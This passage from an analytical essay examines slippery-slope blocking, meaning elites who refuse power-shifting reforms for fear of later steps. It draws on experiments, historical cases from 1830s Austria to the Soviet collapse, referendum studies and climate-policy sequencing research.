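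People may also choose to limit the struggle for power themselves. In *The Political Hare and the Stag Hunt* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), groups of three decided in each round whether to cooperate on a joint project and then how much to spend on gaining power. Power determined how the cooperating players shared the proceeds. A player's power in the next round depended on spending multiplied by current power, so a small lead could grow quickly. If everyone spent the same amount, however, their shares of power didn't change.

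A low cap on spending raised cooperation from 37 to 73 per cent. When players could vote on a cap, most groups learned to agree on a low one. The players started with equal power, so nobody had to give up an advantage to agree. The ruler starts with all the power, so we can't tell from this experiment whether he would accept a similar limit.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test could use the payoffs from the three-state example, with neutral labels and an 80 per cent chance of another round. One person would play the elite and decide whether to adopt the constitution. In one version the constitution would be final, and in another the middle-class player could replace it with democracy. Slippery-slope blocking would be measured by how much more often the elite player refuses in the second version. A third version would add the workers' state from the four-state chain, which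 makes the constitution safe for the elite again.

| Version | Someone who reasons to the end | Someone who looks only at the next payoff | Someone who assumes others always push further |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constitution is final | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Democracy can follow | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Democracy can follow, and then the workers' state | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

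The third version matters because subjects in the second could refuse out of either general distrust or careful reasoning. Repeating the second version with only a 20 per cent chance of another round would test the effect of patience, since a far-sighted elite should then accept. The experimenter should also pay subjects for correctly predicting the middle-class player's choice, to separate those who fail to foresee the slide from those who foresee it and accept anyway. In some sessions a computer could play the middle class, which would rule out refusals based on spite or fairness.

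Such a study would need about 260 people in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 12 percentage points, the size Tingley found, if each person made one decision. Tingley had 36 people in each condition, although each of them played many times.

### What makes a slope believable

Psychologists have mostly studied how people respond to slippery-slope arguments rather than how they choose when they face a slippery slope themselves. *The Psychological Mechanism of the Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) treats such an argument as a warning about consequences, which should be more persuasive to people who think the feared outcome is likely and bad. This is close to the economists' reasoning.

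Corner and colleagues found that people judge a slide from a first step to a feared outcome more likely when the two seem similar. They explain this by the way people stretch categories. Once someone has accepted that one kind of rifle is too dangerous to sell, a slightly less powerful rifle seems more likely to belong in the same category.

That mechanism belongs with the attitude and precedent routes in Volokh's list. A person who judges slippery slopes by how similar the cases are could worry about a reform that shifts no power and overlook a dull procedural clause that shifts much of it.

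Haigh, Wood and Stewart, in *Slippery Slope Arguments Imply Opposition to Change* (2016), also found that people take a slippery-slope argument as a sign that the speaker opposes the first step. They will often be right, but not about a politician who would gladly accept the first step with a guarantee that the later ones wouldn't follow.

### Background checks and the fear of confiscation

Pollsters rarely ask about both the first step and the feared slide, but they have done so on American gun control. In a national Quinnipiac University poll published in April 2013, 91 per cent of voters supported background checks for all gun buyers. Forty-eight per cent of voters thought the government could use the information from those checks to confiscate legally owned guns, and 38 per cent thought it could not.

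These totals imply that at least 39 per cent of all voters supported the checks and also thought they could lead to confiscation. That minimum assumes that everyone who didn't support the checks was among the 48 per cent who thought so, and it is still about four-fifths of that group.

So most people who could imagine the slide still backed the first step, but this doesn't show that they were short-sighted. Someone who says that the government *could* confiscate guns may put the chance at 2 per cent, and a far-sighted person might accept that risk for the sake of the checks. Others own no guns and would lose nothing, and some would have welcomed confiscation. A better test would be the level of support among gun owners who thought confiscation likely, which can't be worked out from the totals.

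Background checks are also an imperfect example of a reform that shifts power, because they wouldn't change who votes on confiscation.

Less than two weeks after the poll, an amendment to expand background checks won 54 votes in the US Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. A measure that nine in ten voters say they support can still fail if its opponents are well organised and care more about the issue. Polls that count every respondent equally provide little evidence about how such a minority reasons.

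### From students to lobbyists

Organised interests probably look further ahead than students do. A trade association can pay people to read draft laws, estimate how a new agency will use its powers, and track who is likely to run it. Even laboratory subjects improved with practice. Tingley's results moved closer to the theory in the second half of each session, and Fischbacher and Schudy's subjects learned within 12 rounds that a veto could benefit them.

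But unlike lobbyists, the students knew the payoffs and the rules, and they saw the results of each choice within minutes. Rosokha and colleagues cite evidence that people become less strategic and more inclined to adapt as they go when a game is complicated, and legislation is far more complicated than any of these games.

Tingley considers it an open question whether results from students apply to political leaders, but sees no clear reason why other people would behave in the opposite way. That seems fair for the direction of an effect, but it is much weaker support for the effect's size. We can't use a gap of 12 percentage points among students who earned about $20 each to estimate how often an industry facing billions of dollars in costs would block a law it could otherwise accept.

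Interest groups also have reasons to warn of slippery slopes whether or not they believe in them. A warning about confiscation can bring in members and donations, and it sounds better than a complaint about paperwork. Public statements are therefore poor evidence of what a group expects, because a lobbyist loses nothing by predicting disaster, whereas subjects in the experiments gave up money when they refused a good offer.

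## Historical reforms and refusals

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs. A historian has to work out from letters, speeches and accounts what a ruler would have gained from a reform, and why he turned it down. In this section, a refusal counts as slippery-slope blocking if it meets four conditions:

1. The decision-maker stood to gain from the first step, taken alone.
2. The step would have moved power to people who wanted more.
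3. The decision-maker, or someone close to the decision, voiced the fear at the time.
4. Refusal followed.

The first condition is the hardest to establish. It excludes rulers who were content with existing institutions and would have refused even a reform that was sure to be the last. The third condition guards against attributing motives to people in hindsight.

### Railways and revolution

Francis I of Austria, who died in 1835, came close to stating the theory. According to the historian Jerome Blum, he refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". His officials opposed large factories because they thought industrial workers would carry revolutionary ideas.

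Nicholas I of Russia, whose reign began with an attempted coup in 1825, had the same worry. The historian Paul Gregory writes that the Russian state expected factories to gather discontented workers in cities, railways to let them move about, and education to turn them against the monarchy. Both empires changed course after a shock. The Habsburgs began to promote industry after the revolutions of 1848, and Russia began building railways on a large scale after losing the Crimean War in 1856.

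Economists call the motive a "political replacement effect". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tsar collects 100 without railways and 120 with them, but that railways cut his chance of keeping the throne from 90 to 70 per cent. He can expect 90 if he refuses and 84 if he builds, so he refuses. If he also faces a war, which he has a 60 per cent chance of surviving without railways and a 90 per cent chance with them, refusing is worth 54 and building about 76, so he builds. A ruler whose throne was safe with or without railways would build them even if he had no foreign enemy. This may be why British landowners, who had the House of Lords to protect them, did little to resist industry.

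The Austrian and Russian cases meet the third condition well and the others less well. Industry would have brought both emperors revenue and better-equipped armies, but many of their nobles lived off unfree labour and had reasons to dislike factories regardless of what industry led to later. Industry would also have shifted power only indirectly, by drawing crowds into cities.

The Russian refusal was also less complete than the usual story suggests. Nicholas allowed more than the single railway sometimes attributed to him. A short line outside St Petersburg opened in 1837, another linked Warsaw to the Austrian border in the 1840s, and Nicholas himself ordered the line from St Petersburg to Moscow over the objections of several ministers. *Russian Railways and Economic Development* (Munro, 2013) lists more ordinary obstacles, including serfdom, primitive agriculture and the vast distances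 between the country's resources. The distances would have been an obstacle even for a tsar who had no fear of railways. Serfdom is harder to separate from the tsars' own choices, because they could have abolished it earlier than they did.

### Armies too weak to win

Civil wars lasted about a year and a half on average between 1900 and 1944, and more than four years after the Second World War. Acemoglu, Vindigni and Ticchi (2010) offer one explanation in *Persistence of Civil Wars*: an army strong enough to defeat the rebels is also strong enough to overthrow the government.

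In their model, the government can't credibly promise to keep the army at its wartime size, because it will want to shrink it once the war is over, and the soldiers know this. A medium-sized army therefore wins the war and then seizes power if it can. A small army can't stage a coup, but it may leave the war running for years. The government's third option is an army so large that nobody could cut it. Such an army has no need to take over, although it will demand permanently high pay. Giving the soldiers more power than the war requires can thus make them less dangerous to the government.

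The only historical evidence for this is in one footnote, which cites Zaire under Mobutu as a regime that kept its army weak during a civil war, "most likely" for fear of what a stronger army would do. The footnote cites no statement by Mobutu or anyone around him, so the case as presented fails the third condition. Its Egyptian example is stronger, because Egypt's army attempted a coup just when President Sadat tried to reduce its size.

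The first condition has a further difficulty. The model predicts weak armies where the war costs the rulers little, for instance because the fighting is far from the mines that provide their income. But those rulers also have the least to gain from winning, so a small army might just mean they didn't care. A better case would be a government that was losing a lot of money to the rebels and still refused to strengthen its army.

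### Turkey's banned parties

Turkey's Constitutional Court closed the religious Welfare Party in January 1998, after the generals had pressured its leader to resign as prime minister, and closed its successor in 2001. Secular Turks said that such parties would win power through elections and then dismantle the secular state. They often cited a remark attributed to Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then mayor of Istanbul, that democracy was like a tram, which you get off when you reach your stop.

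The fear, the transfer of power and the refusal are easy to document. It is much less clear that the generals and judges would have liked religious parties in parliament even if nothing further had followed. The people who most resembled the ruler in the model were probably secular liberals who wanted freer politics and membership of the European Union but put up with the bans. It is hard to say how many of them reasoned this way.

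Erdoğan's new party won Turkey's 2002 election. In 2008 the Constitutional Court came within one vote of closing the party. A referendum in 2010 changed how the country chose its senior judges, and another in 2017 concentrated executive power in the presidency. *A Long Battle* (Somer, 2025) treats the outcome as democratic backsliding, which the opposition has resisted by "trench warfare".

The later events may only partly vindicate the people who supported the bans. The court had nearly abolished the party, which gave it a strong reason to change the court. The attempt to prevent the slide may therefore have helped to cause it, as in the coin-toss example, where each group strikes because it expects the other to. We can't tell from the later events what the same politicians would have done if the courts had left them alone.

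### Britain's "final" reform

In 1832 the British parliament took the step that the ruler in the three-state example refuses. Before then, at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote. Large industrial towns such as Manchester had no members of parliament (MPs) of their own, while landowners in effect appointed the members for many near-empty boroughs. The Great Reform Act moved seats to the industrial towns and the counties, and gave the vote to men who occupied property above a certain value. The electorate rose to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population.

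Earl Grey, the Whig prime minister, told the Lords that he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". He opposed universal suffrage and the secret ballot, and wanted the 1832 Reform Act to end hopes of them. Lord John Russell, who had introduced the bill, was still defending the Act as a final settlement in 1837, which earned him the nickname "Finality Jack".

His opponents didn't believe the reform would be final. Sir Robert Peel, a leading Tory, said he was unwilling to open a door that he saw no prospect of closing. The Tory MP John Wilson Croker expected the country to end up with no king and no lords. The Duke of Wellington, however, was content with the existing system rather than afraid of what would follow reform. As prime minister in November 1830, he had declared that the system could hardly be improved. Peel and Wellington voted the same way, so we can't infer their different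 reasons from their votes alone.

Peel correctly predicted that the 1832 Reform Act would lead to further reform. Parliament extended the vote again in 1867 and 1884, introduced the secret ballot in 1872, and gave the vote to all adult men and most women over 30 in 1918. Croker was wrong that the Act would end the monarchy, and the Lords kept their veto over legislation until 1911.

The 1832 Reform Act did strengthen the people who wanted further reform. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism* that places that gained representation petitioned parliament more afterwards, partly because they had become better organised, while losing representation had the opposite effect. Economic policy also changed when parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that protected landowners' grain, in 1846. Many of the Tories who voted against repeal thought the Reform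 Act had given power to the manufacturers.

But the next extension of the vote took 35 years. The Chartists, a mass movement for universal male suffrage, presented huge petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, and parliament rejected all three. When the Chartists gathered in London in April 1848, tens of thousands of men, many of them middle-class, signed up as special constables to keep order. The new voters had got what they wanted and feared the people below them, the same conditions that make the constitution safe in the four-state chain.

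A delay that long matters a great deal to an elite deciding whether to reform. In the three-state example, a delay of only 22 years between the first reform and democracy was enough to make the reform acceptable to an elite that gave each year 95 per cent of the weight of the year before.

### What moved voters and MPs in 1831

The election of 1831 was in effect a referendum on the bill, and it followed the Swing riots, a wave of violence by farm labourers. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used this timing to test whether fear of revolution leads people with power to share it. They mapped 2,818 riots, counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, and compared the counts with the share of seats won by the pro-reform Whigs and Radicals, controlling for earlier election results, patronage, population and occupations.

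Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the pro-reform share. By this estimate, the riots raised the share in the average constituency from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 48.1 per cent. The actual share in 1831 was 56.6 per cent, so the riots account for about 38 per cent of the increase, although Aidt and Franck describe it as about half. When they matched constituencies that had seen more than one riot with similar ones that had not, the difference was about 14 percentage points.

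Riots might have broken out in places that were already changing their minds about reform. To address this, Aidt and Franck used the spread of the riots along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the first three took place. A constituency's distance from Sevenoaks helps to predict how many riots it saw, and should have had no other effect on its vote. This method gives an estimate of 2.53 percentage points per riot, about five times the first estimate.

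The direction of the effect looks fairly solid, because local riots did not predict how well the Whigs had done in 1830, before most of the violence, and riots more than 50 kilometres away made no clear difference in 1831. The size of the effect is much less certain. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, found that the two estimates differ because the method does not account for the uneven, nonlinear effect of riots.

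The Act also did not give the vote to the landless labourers who rioted in 1830, and they had to wait until 1884 for it. In the threat-of-revolution model, the elite gives the vote to the people it fears. The voters of 1831 may have been trying to win the support of the middle class against the labourers, which is a somewhat different bargain from the one in the model.

MPs seem to have responded to different pressures. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, studied the vote of 22 March 1831, when the bill passed its second reading by 302 to 301. They tested whether the votes of the 466 English members present were related to unrest, meetings and petitions in the areas they represented, and to what each member stood to gain, taking party into account. The rural riots had no detectable effect. When they considered violence in towns alone, 10,000 more participants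 raised the chance of a vote for reform by 24 percentage points. But once they included petitions and peaceful meetings about reform, only the peaceful pressure was statistically significant.

Self-interest also affected the vote. The bill raised the number of county seats from 80 to 144, partly to compensate landowners for the boroughs they would lose, and members for county seats were 27 percentage points more likely to support it. The majority was one vote, so almost any of these influences could have decided the result.

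Both studies explain why people accepted the bill, but neither measured the fear of further reform. We can therefore only guess how many of the 301 opponents would have voted for the bill if they had been given a believable guarantee that no more reforms would follow. The Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831 and gave way the following June, after more unrest and a promise from the king to create enough new peers to outvote them.

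### A small reform refused, and a large one bargained over

In 1866 a Liberal government proposed a modest extension of the British franchise that would have added about 400,000 voters. Robert Lowe, a Liberal MP, warned that there would be no natural place to stop and led a rebellion that helped the Conservatives defeat the bill. The next year a Conservative government passed a much larger extension that added about a million. These events fit well with Volokh's warning that a public denied a small reform may demand a bigger one. But Lowe doesn't fit the model, because he thought most working men unfit to vote and would have opposed the smaller bill even if no further extension had followed.

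The 1884 dispute over voting reform is a closer match. Gladstone's Liberal government wanted to extend the vote to householders in the counties, including farm labourers. The Conservatives in the Lords, led by Lord Salisbury, said they would accept this only if they first saw how the government meant to redraw the constituencies. They feared the Liberals would otherwise win an election with the new voters and then draw the boundaries to suit themselves. The Lords held up the bill in July. In November the party leaders met privately and agreed on the new map, and the Lords let the extension of the vote through.

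In this case, the blockers ended their refusal when they received a guarantee about the next step. That is strong evidence, though not conclusive, that the next step was what worried them. Salisbury also had little enthusiasm for a wider franchise, and the agreed map, with its many single-member suburban seats, was good for his party, so the agreement gave him a political gain as well as reassurance.

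### When the slide outran the reformer

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in 1985 and wanted to revive socialism rather than end it. He allowed open criticism, and in 1989 he held partly competitive elections to a new national congress, with a third of its 2,250 seats reserved for the Communist Party and other official organisations. In early 1990 the party gave up its constitutional monopoly on power, and the fifteen republics elected their own parliaments. Boris Yeltsin used Russia's parliament to build a rival government. In August 1991 a group of senior officials tried to seize power the day before several republics were due to sign a treaty loosening the union. Their failure sped up the breakup they had tried to stop, and the Soviet Union had ceased to exist by the end of December.

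The second of the four conditions clearly holds, since each reform gave power to people who used it to go further. But Gorbachev went ahead, so the slide happened without any blocking. The case also counts against the assumption that rulers foresee the whole path, because Gorbachev misjudged where his reforms would lead even though he had every reason to think about it and better information than almost anyone.

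Poland's communists were more careful but did no better. In 1989 they agreed to partly free elections that reserved 65 per cent of the seats in the lower house for them and their allies. Solidarity, the opposition movement, won every lower-house seat it was allowed to contest. The communists did not have a majority on their own, so they depended on two small parties that had supported them for decades. Those parties then changed sides, and by September Poland had a prime minister from Solidarity.

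Soon after becoming leader of the Chinese Communist Party in 2012, Xi Jinping reportedly told officials that nobody in the Soviet party had been man enough to resist its collapse. Around the same time, his colleague Wang Qishan was recommending the book on the French Revolution in which Tocqueville remarked that a bad government is usually in most danger when it starts to reform.

The Soviet collapse under Gorbachev can at most have hardened the Chinese leadership's existing refusal of political reform, because China's leaders sent the army against protesters in June 1989, two and a half years before the Soviet Union dissolved. We also do not know that they would welcome competitive elections of any kind, even with a guarantee. The Soviet lesson is also open to dispute, because falling oil revenue, nationalism in the republics and Gorbachev's reluctance to use force on a large scale all helped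 bring down the union.

### Two guarantees that broke

The Missouri Compromise of 1820 admitted Missouri to the United States as a slave state and Maine as a free one, and banned slavery in the rest of the Louisiana Purchase north of a fixed line. It kept the number of senators from slave and free states equal in the Senate, where slaveholders could block any federal move against slavery. Congress kept admitting slave and free states in roughly equal numbers for the next three decades. The compromise reassured slaveholders but harmed enslaved people, who had no say in it and whose number grew from about 1.5 million in 1820 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

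The balance ended in 1850, when California joined as a free state with no slave state to match it. The country had taken a great deal of land from Mexico, and the old line did not cover it. In 1854 Congress repealed the line to let settlers in Kansas and Nebraska decide whether to allow slavery. Neither part of the guarantee had any special legal protection. The equal number of states was only a custom, and the line was an ordinary law that a simple majority in each chamber could repeal.

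Lebanon's National Pact of 1943 was an unwritten agreement between Christian and Muslim leaders at independence. The president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim, and parliament would have six Christians for every five Muslims. Christians gave up French protection in return, and Muslims gave up the aim of joining a larger Arab state.

The shares reflected a census taken in 1932, and Lebanon has not held another since. As the Muslim share of the population grew, a new count would have reopened the whole bargain, so its beneficiaries had a strong reason to avoid even this first step. The frozen shares were partly responsible for the civil war that broke out in 1975, but the arrival of armed Palestinian groups and interference by neighbouring states also contributed heavily. The agreement that helped to end the war gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of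 seats and moved powers from the president to the cabinet.

The American guarantee failed because it was too easy to change once the majority wanted to, and the Lebanese one failed because it was too hard to adjust as the country changed. Both still lasted more than 30 years. In the three-state example, an elite with a β of 0.9 needed a guarantee to last only 11 periods for the first step to be worthwhile, so a guarantee that eventually breaks may still last long enough.

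### How far to trust these cases

| Refusal | Gain from the step alone | Power would move | Fear voiced at the time | Refusal followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habsburg railways and industry | Likely for the emperor, doubtful for nobles | Indirectly | Yes | Yes, but it weakened after 1835 |
| Russian railways and industry | Likely for the tsar, doubtful for nobles | Indirectly | Yes | Partly |
| Zaire's weak army | Unclear | Yes | No statement cited | Yes |
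| Turkish party bans | Doubtful for generals and judges | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 2002 |
| Lords, 1831 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | For less than a year |
| Lords, 1884 | Possible | Yes | Yes | Until the parties agreed on seats |

No case in the table clearly meets all four conditions, and the first column is the weakest. This may be because true blocking is rare, or because the evidence for it seldom survives. Reforms that pass leave behind debates, votes and new institutions, while a ruler's refusal in private conversation leaves no evidence unless someone present writes it down.

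The theorists also picked most of these examples because they fit the model. That is reasonable for illustration, but we can't learn much from six refusals about how often such fears prevent reform unless we also know how many rulers had the same fears and went ahead, as Grey and Gorbachev did for different reasons. Critics of the wider theory that elites hold their countries back to protect their power have complained of a systematic bias in its interpretation of history. The count of Russian railways is a small example of how closer study can weaken a neat account.

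Politicians' stated fears, like lobbyists' warnings, may be rhetoric. In 1831, warning of revolution was more respectable than admitting that one's family owned two seats in parliament. Private letters are somewhat better evidence than speeches, and a politician's change of mind after being offered a guarantee is better still. Of the refusals in the table, only the one in 1884 ended this way.

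## Statistical studies: do first laws lead to stronger ones?

A ruler who refuses a constitution for fear of democracy is right only if constitutions often lead to democracy. The handful of historical cases can't show how often that happens. A better test would take many first laws, chosen without regard to what came next, and count how many led to stronger ones.

Nobody appears to have counted how often a first law that shifts power leads to a stronger one. The closest evidence comes from two studies of American referendums and a group of studies on climate policy.

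### After a close vote

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced the later history of more than 800 U.S. state policies that came within 2.5 percentage points of the vote share they needed in referendums since 1900. He used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff, here policies that barely passed and policies that barely failed. Because luck largely decides which side such cases fall on, he can attribute later differences to the result of the vote rather than to the policies' popularity.

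*How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023) reports that a century after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed at a later attempt, mostly within the first few years or decades, and after that the gap hardly changed. The paper reports a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums.

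Freitas-Groff thinks the explanation is attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back to normal, and few people bother to repeal a law that passed or revive one that failed. He found no evidence that policies change people's minds or build their own support over time. This counts against the theory in Coate and Morris's *Policy Persistence* that a policy leads its beneficiaries to do things that make them value it more later.

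His main figures record whether a policy, or some version of it, was in force, so they don't distinguish a law that voters later tightened from one they left alone. He looked separately for slippery slopes and backlash, and found suggestive signs of both, but only to a small degree. That search covered only later changes to the same policy, so it could detect a ban on small hen cages leading to a ban on larger ones, but not to other animal welfare laws. In the economists' models, a group that gains power from one law can use that power to pass quite different ones, which this kind of search would mostly miss.

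The study provides more evidence about whether refusing works. Over 60 per cent of the policies that narrowly failed were not in force a century later, so opponents' narrow victories usually lasted. Volokh warned that a public denied a modest measure may demand a drastic one, but Freitas-Groff found that proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and opponents of those bills did better by refusing than they would have by giving in.

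Persistence could also help someone who wants a ceiling on later rules. If 80 per cent of laws last a century and the losses are spread evenly, only about 0.2 per cent disappear each year. But these laws seem to have lasted because they stopped attracting attention. A ceiling that a newly powerful group wanted to remove would attract plenty, and Freitas-Groff found that policies likely to attract attention were less persistent.

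### Do winners come back for more?

Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, asked more directly what advocates do after they win. A narrow win might encourage them to ask for more, or it might satisfy them. The researchers studied 1,640 local referendums on spending public money to preserve open land, held in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. For example, Park Ridge, New Jersey, voted in 2003, 2009, 2010 and 2012, and they treated each of these votes in turn as the first and counted what followed.

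Over the next five years, places that had narrowly lost held 0.47 more referendums than places that had narrowly won, and passed 0.28 more. Counting the first measure, the narrow winners were therefore ahead by 1 − 0.28, or about 0.7 measures. A first success partly replaced later ones, since the winners would have been ahead by more than one measure if one success tended to produce others.

Towns that lost a vote also asked for about 40 per cent less money per resident the next time than towns that won. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Gill and colleagues looked only at close votes, so it may just reflect how much different towns wanted open land. Both comparisons give little sign that losing made advocates ask for more.

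This is good evidence about one kind of law, but a kind that is fairly unlikely to start a slippery slope. A town that has bought the farm it wanted has less left to buy. Buying a farm also doesn't change who votes in the next referendum, so the ruler's problem hardly arises.

### Subsidies first, carbon prices later

Researchers on climate policy have a much more developed account of how first laws lead to stronger ones. Many economists think the cheapest way to cut greenhouse gas emissions is to put a price on them, through a tax or a market in permits, but voters and industries tend to resist this. *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) argues that leaders such as California and the European Union got around the resistance by supporting clean technology first. That support made the technology cheaper and created businesses with an interest in further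 emissions cuts. But the favoured firms could also extract too much public money, and a country could lock itself into poor choices.

*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a general strategy of using today's policy to remove the barriers to a stricter one later. These barriers include cost and the way a policy distributes gains and losses, as one co-author explained in a Legal Planet post of the same title (2018). Another co-author, the political scientist Nina Kelsey, coined the phrase "green spiral" for the resulting process. A growing clean energy industry provides political support for more ambitious policy, which makes the industry grow further (Legal Planet, *Step-by-Step*, 2024). The 2017 paper illustrated the framework with Germany and California but didn't test it statistically.

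Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, checked whether countries adopt policies in this order. They sorted climate policies into six sectors and eight types, including subsidies, regulations and carbon prices. Fifteen countries in their data had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. In 12 of them, the price tended to come after all seven other types. The average gap between the earlier policies and the price ranged from about 5 years in the EU countries to about 18 in Canada.

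Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year had already used about 11 more of the 48 combinations than countries that hadn't adopted one. Adopters with more policies already in place also tended to start with a higher price, although this result depends more on which countries are in the sample. If it holds up, having more policies first leads to a higher starting price, which would concern opponents of carbon pricing.

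### Order and cause

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, but the dates alone can't show that the first extension caused the later ones. The order in which governments adopt climate policies can't show causation by itself either. If subsidies are easy to pass and taxes are hard, governments that pass both will usually pass subsidies first, even if the subsidies do nothing to help the taxes pass.

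A government may also have planned the carbon price all along and passed the other policies to prepare for it. Linsenmeier and colleagues call this the "ex-ante" channel, as opposed to the "ex-post" channel, in which earlier policies make a price more likely. An opponent would want to know which channel is at work, because a subsidy is a sign of the government's intentions in the first but helps create new demand for further policy in the second.

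Another factor, such as wealth or a shortage of fossil fuels, could cause both steps. When Linsenmeier and colleagues controlled for more of these characteristics, the link between earlier policies and carbon prices weakened, and they decline to call it causal. The 15 countries also provide fewer than 15 independent cases, because five of them got their carbon price through a single EU scheme.

The bigger problem for estimating how often slides happen is that the ordering covers only countries that ended up with a carbon price. All of them could have started with subsidies even if most countries that start with subsidies never adopt one. In the published version, *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (2022), Linsenmeier and colleagues write that sequencing had become an "influential narrative" with little evidence beyond case studies and selected policies.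 Their work shows that the pattern is widespread but does not identify its cause.

Surveys give slightly more direct evidence of the mechanism. *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of Swiss voters taken just before a June 2021 referendum on a climate law. Respondents were shown carbon pricing proposals whose details varied at random. People who thought earlier climate policies had worked were more willing to accept higher prices, and the link was particularly clear among conservatives. People with more charging stations for electric cars nearby were also more supportive of carbon prices in the transport sector.

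But the random part of the experiment was the proposals. Montfort and colleagues couldn't assign people their opinions of earlier policies, or decide who lived near a charging station. Someone who likes climate policy in general may both believe that it works and want more of it. (The Swiss narrowly rejected the law.)

A German survey experiment, *Public support for more ambitious climate policies*, found that moving from existing policies to more ambitious ones reduces support, especially when the description focuses on a higher carbon price. The two results are compatible because a first law can make the second more popular than it would otherwise have been, even if the second is still less popular than the first.

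### A constituency for more

Reformers publish this strategy. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean energy and electric cars without putting a general price on carbon. *Laying Green Groundwork* (Driscoll 2025), a brief for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, praises the Act for building "a greener constituency that can eventually handle a carbon price". An oil company that read this would learn that supporters of the subsidies see them as a route to a carbon price, and would have the ruler's reason to oppose even subsidies it could otherwise accept.

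The constituency for the subsidies didn't stop Congress from cutting many of them back in the One Big Beautiful Bill in 2025, less than three years after the act passed. Driscoll argues that the act needed more time. His account gives no evidence that fear of a carbon price motivated the cuts, and members of Congress who simply disliked the spending would have voted for them anyway, so the case doesn't show slippery-slope blocking. It does show that a first law can fail to create enough support to keep its own provisions in place, let alone to pass the next law.

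Meckling and colleagues attribute two benefits to early climate policies: they create new interest groups and make technology cheaper. The new interest groups give an opponent a reason to refuse an early policy, because they make stronger policies more likely, but cheaper technology is a reason to accept it, because it makes those stronger policies less burdensome.

The second effect can be large. In the three-state example, an elite with a β of 0.9 accepts a slide risk of up to 5.6 per cent a period. If democracy were worth 5 a period to it instead of 2, the same formula would give

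q ≤ (0.1 × 2)/(0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.22.

The elite would then accept a risk of about 22 per cent a period, four times as much. These payoffs are again invented, and applying them to climate policy is an inference. A reformer who expects resistance therefore has a reason to prefer first steps that reduce the harm of later steps to the opponent over those that mainly recruit allies. Subsidies for clean technology do some of both, but an oil company can't easily switch to making solar panels, so it may notice only that the subsidies recruit allies for reform.

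Early subsidies also don't reduce the penalties a country needs later. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, which simulates the US energy system, found that a strategy that starts with subsidies still requires later penalties of similar size to those in a strategy that starts with penalties. A government committed to its target would therefore still have to introduce penalties. The simulation doesn't model politics, however, and a government may not be committed to its target or may lose the next election.

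### How likely is a slide?

Linsenmeier and colleagues plot 21 countries without a carbon price alongside the 15 with one. As a very rough estimate, then, 15 out of 36, or 42 per cent, had made the move by the end of 2020. The 21 include South Korea, which had run a national permit market since 2015, and Australia, which introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later. Counting both gives 17 out of 36, or 47 per cent.

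To compare these shares with the risk an elite would accept, we have to convert them to yearly rates, which depend on how long each country had been in a position to slide. Countries started at different times, so we use three possible durations in the table.

| Years each country was at risk | Yearly rate if 15 of 36 slid | Yearly rate if 17 of 36 slid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
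| 30 | 1.8% | 2.1% |

An elite with a β of 0.9 would accept the first reform at every rate in the table except 6.2 per cent. With a β of 0.95, it would accept only at rates up to 2.6 per cent, which are those in the bottom row, and with a β of 0.99 it would refuse at all of them. At face value, slides in climate policy are common enough to deter a very patient opponent but not a moderately patient one.

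I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the limits come from invented payoffs and a period in the model need not be a year. Democracy in the model is also permanent and costs the elite two-thirds of its income, whereas many carbon prices have been low and Australia's lasted two years. A milder or reversible slide would be worth risking at much higher rates.

The table also leaves out what would have happened if the first laws had failed, since the feared outcome may arrive anyway. Suppose democracy has a chance r of arriving in each period after a refusal, and a chance q after a reform. Compared with democracy, the elite is 4 a period better off under absolutism and 6 better off under the constitution, for as long as each one lasts. It accepts the reform if

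6/(1 − β(1 − q)) ≥ 4/(1 − β(1 − r)),

which at a β of 0.9 becomes

q ≤ 0.056 + 1.5r.

If democracy has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each period even when the elite refuses the reform, the elite will accept the reform as long as the risk afterwards is no more than 8.6 per cent. If the reform doesn't change the risk, the elite should always accept it, however high the risk is. The choice therefore depends on how much the first law adds to the risk, and counting how often first laws led to stronger ones doesn't measure that increase.

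For carbon prices, r is probably well above zero. More recent adopters seem to have introduced a price with fewer earlier policies in place, and Linsenmeier and colleagues suggest that falling technology costs and countries copying one another may partly explain this. Opponents could not have stopped either by blocking every early climate law at home. But r can't be estimated cleanly from these data, because the countries without a carbon price had also adopted many other climate policies, on average about 24 of the 48 combinations by 2020.

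A different bias could make slides look too rare. If people do block the first laws most likely to lead to a slide, the laws that pass are the safer ones. Close referendums reduce this problem, since luck decides which of them pass, but opponents may have kept the proposals they feared most off the ballot.

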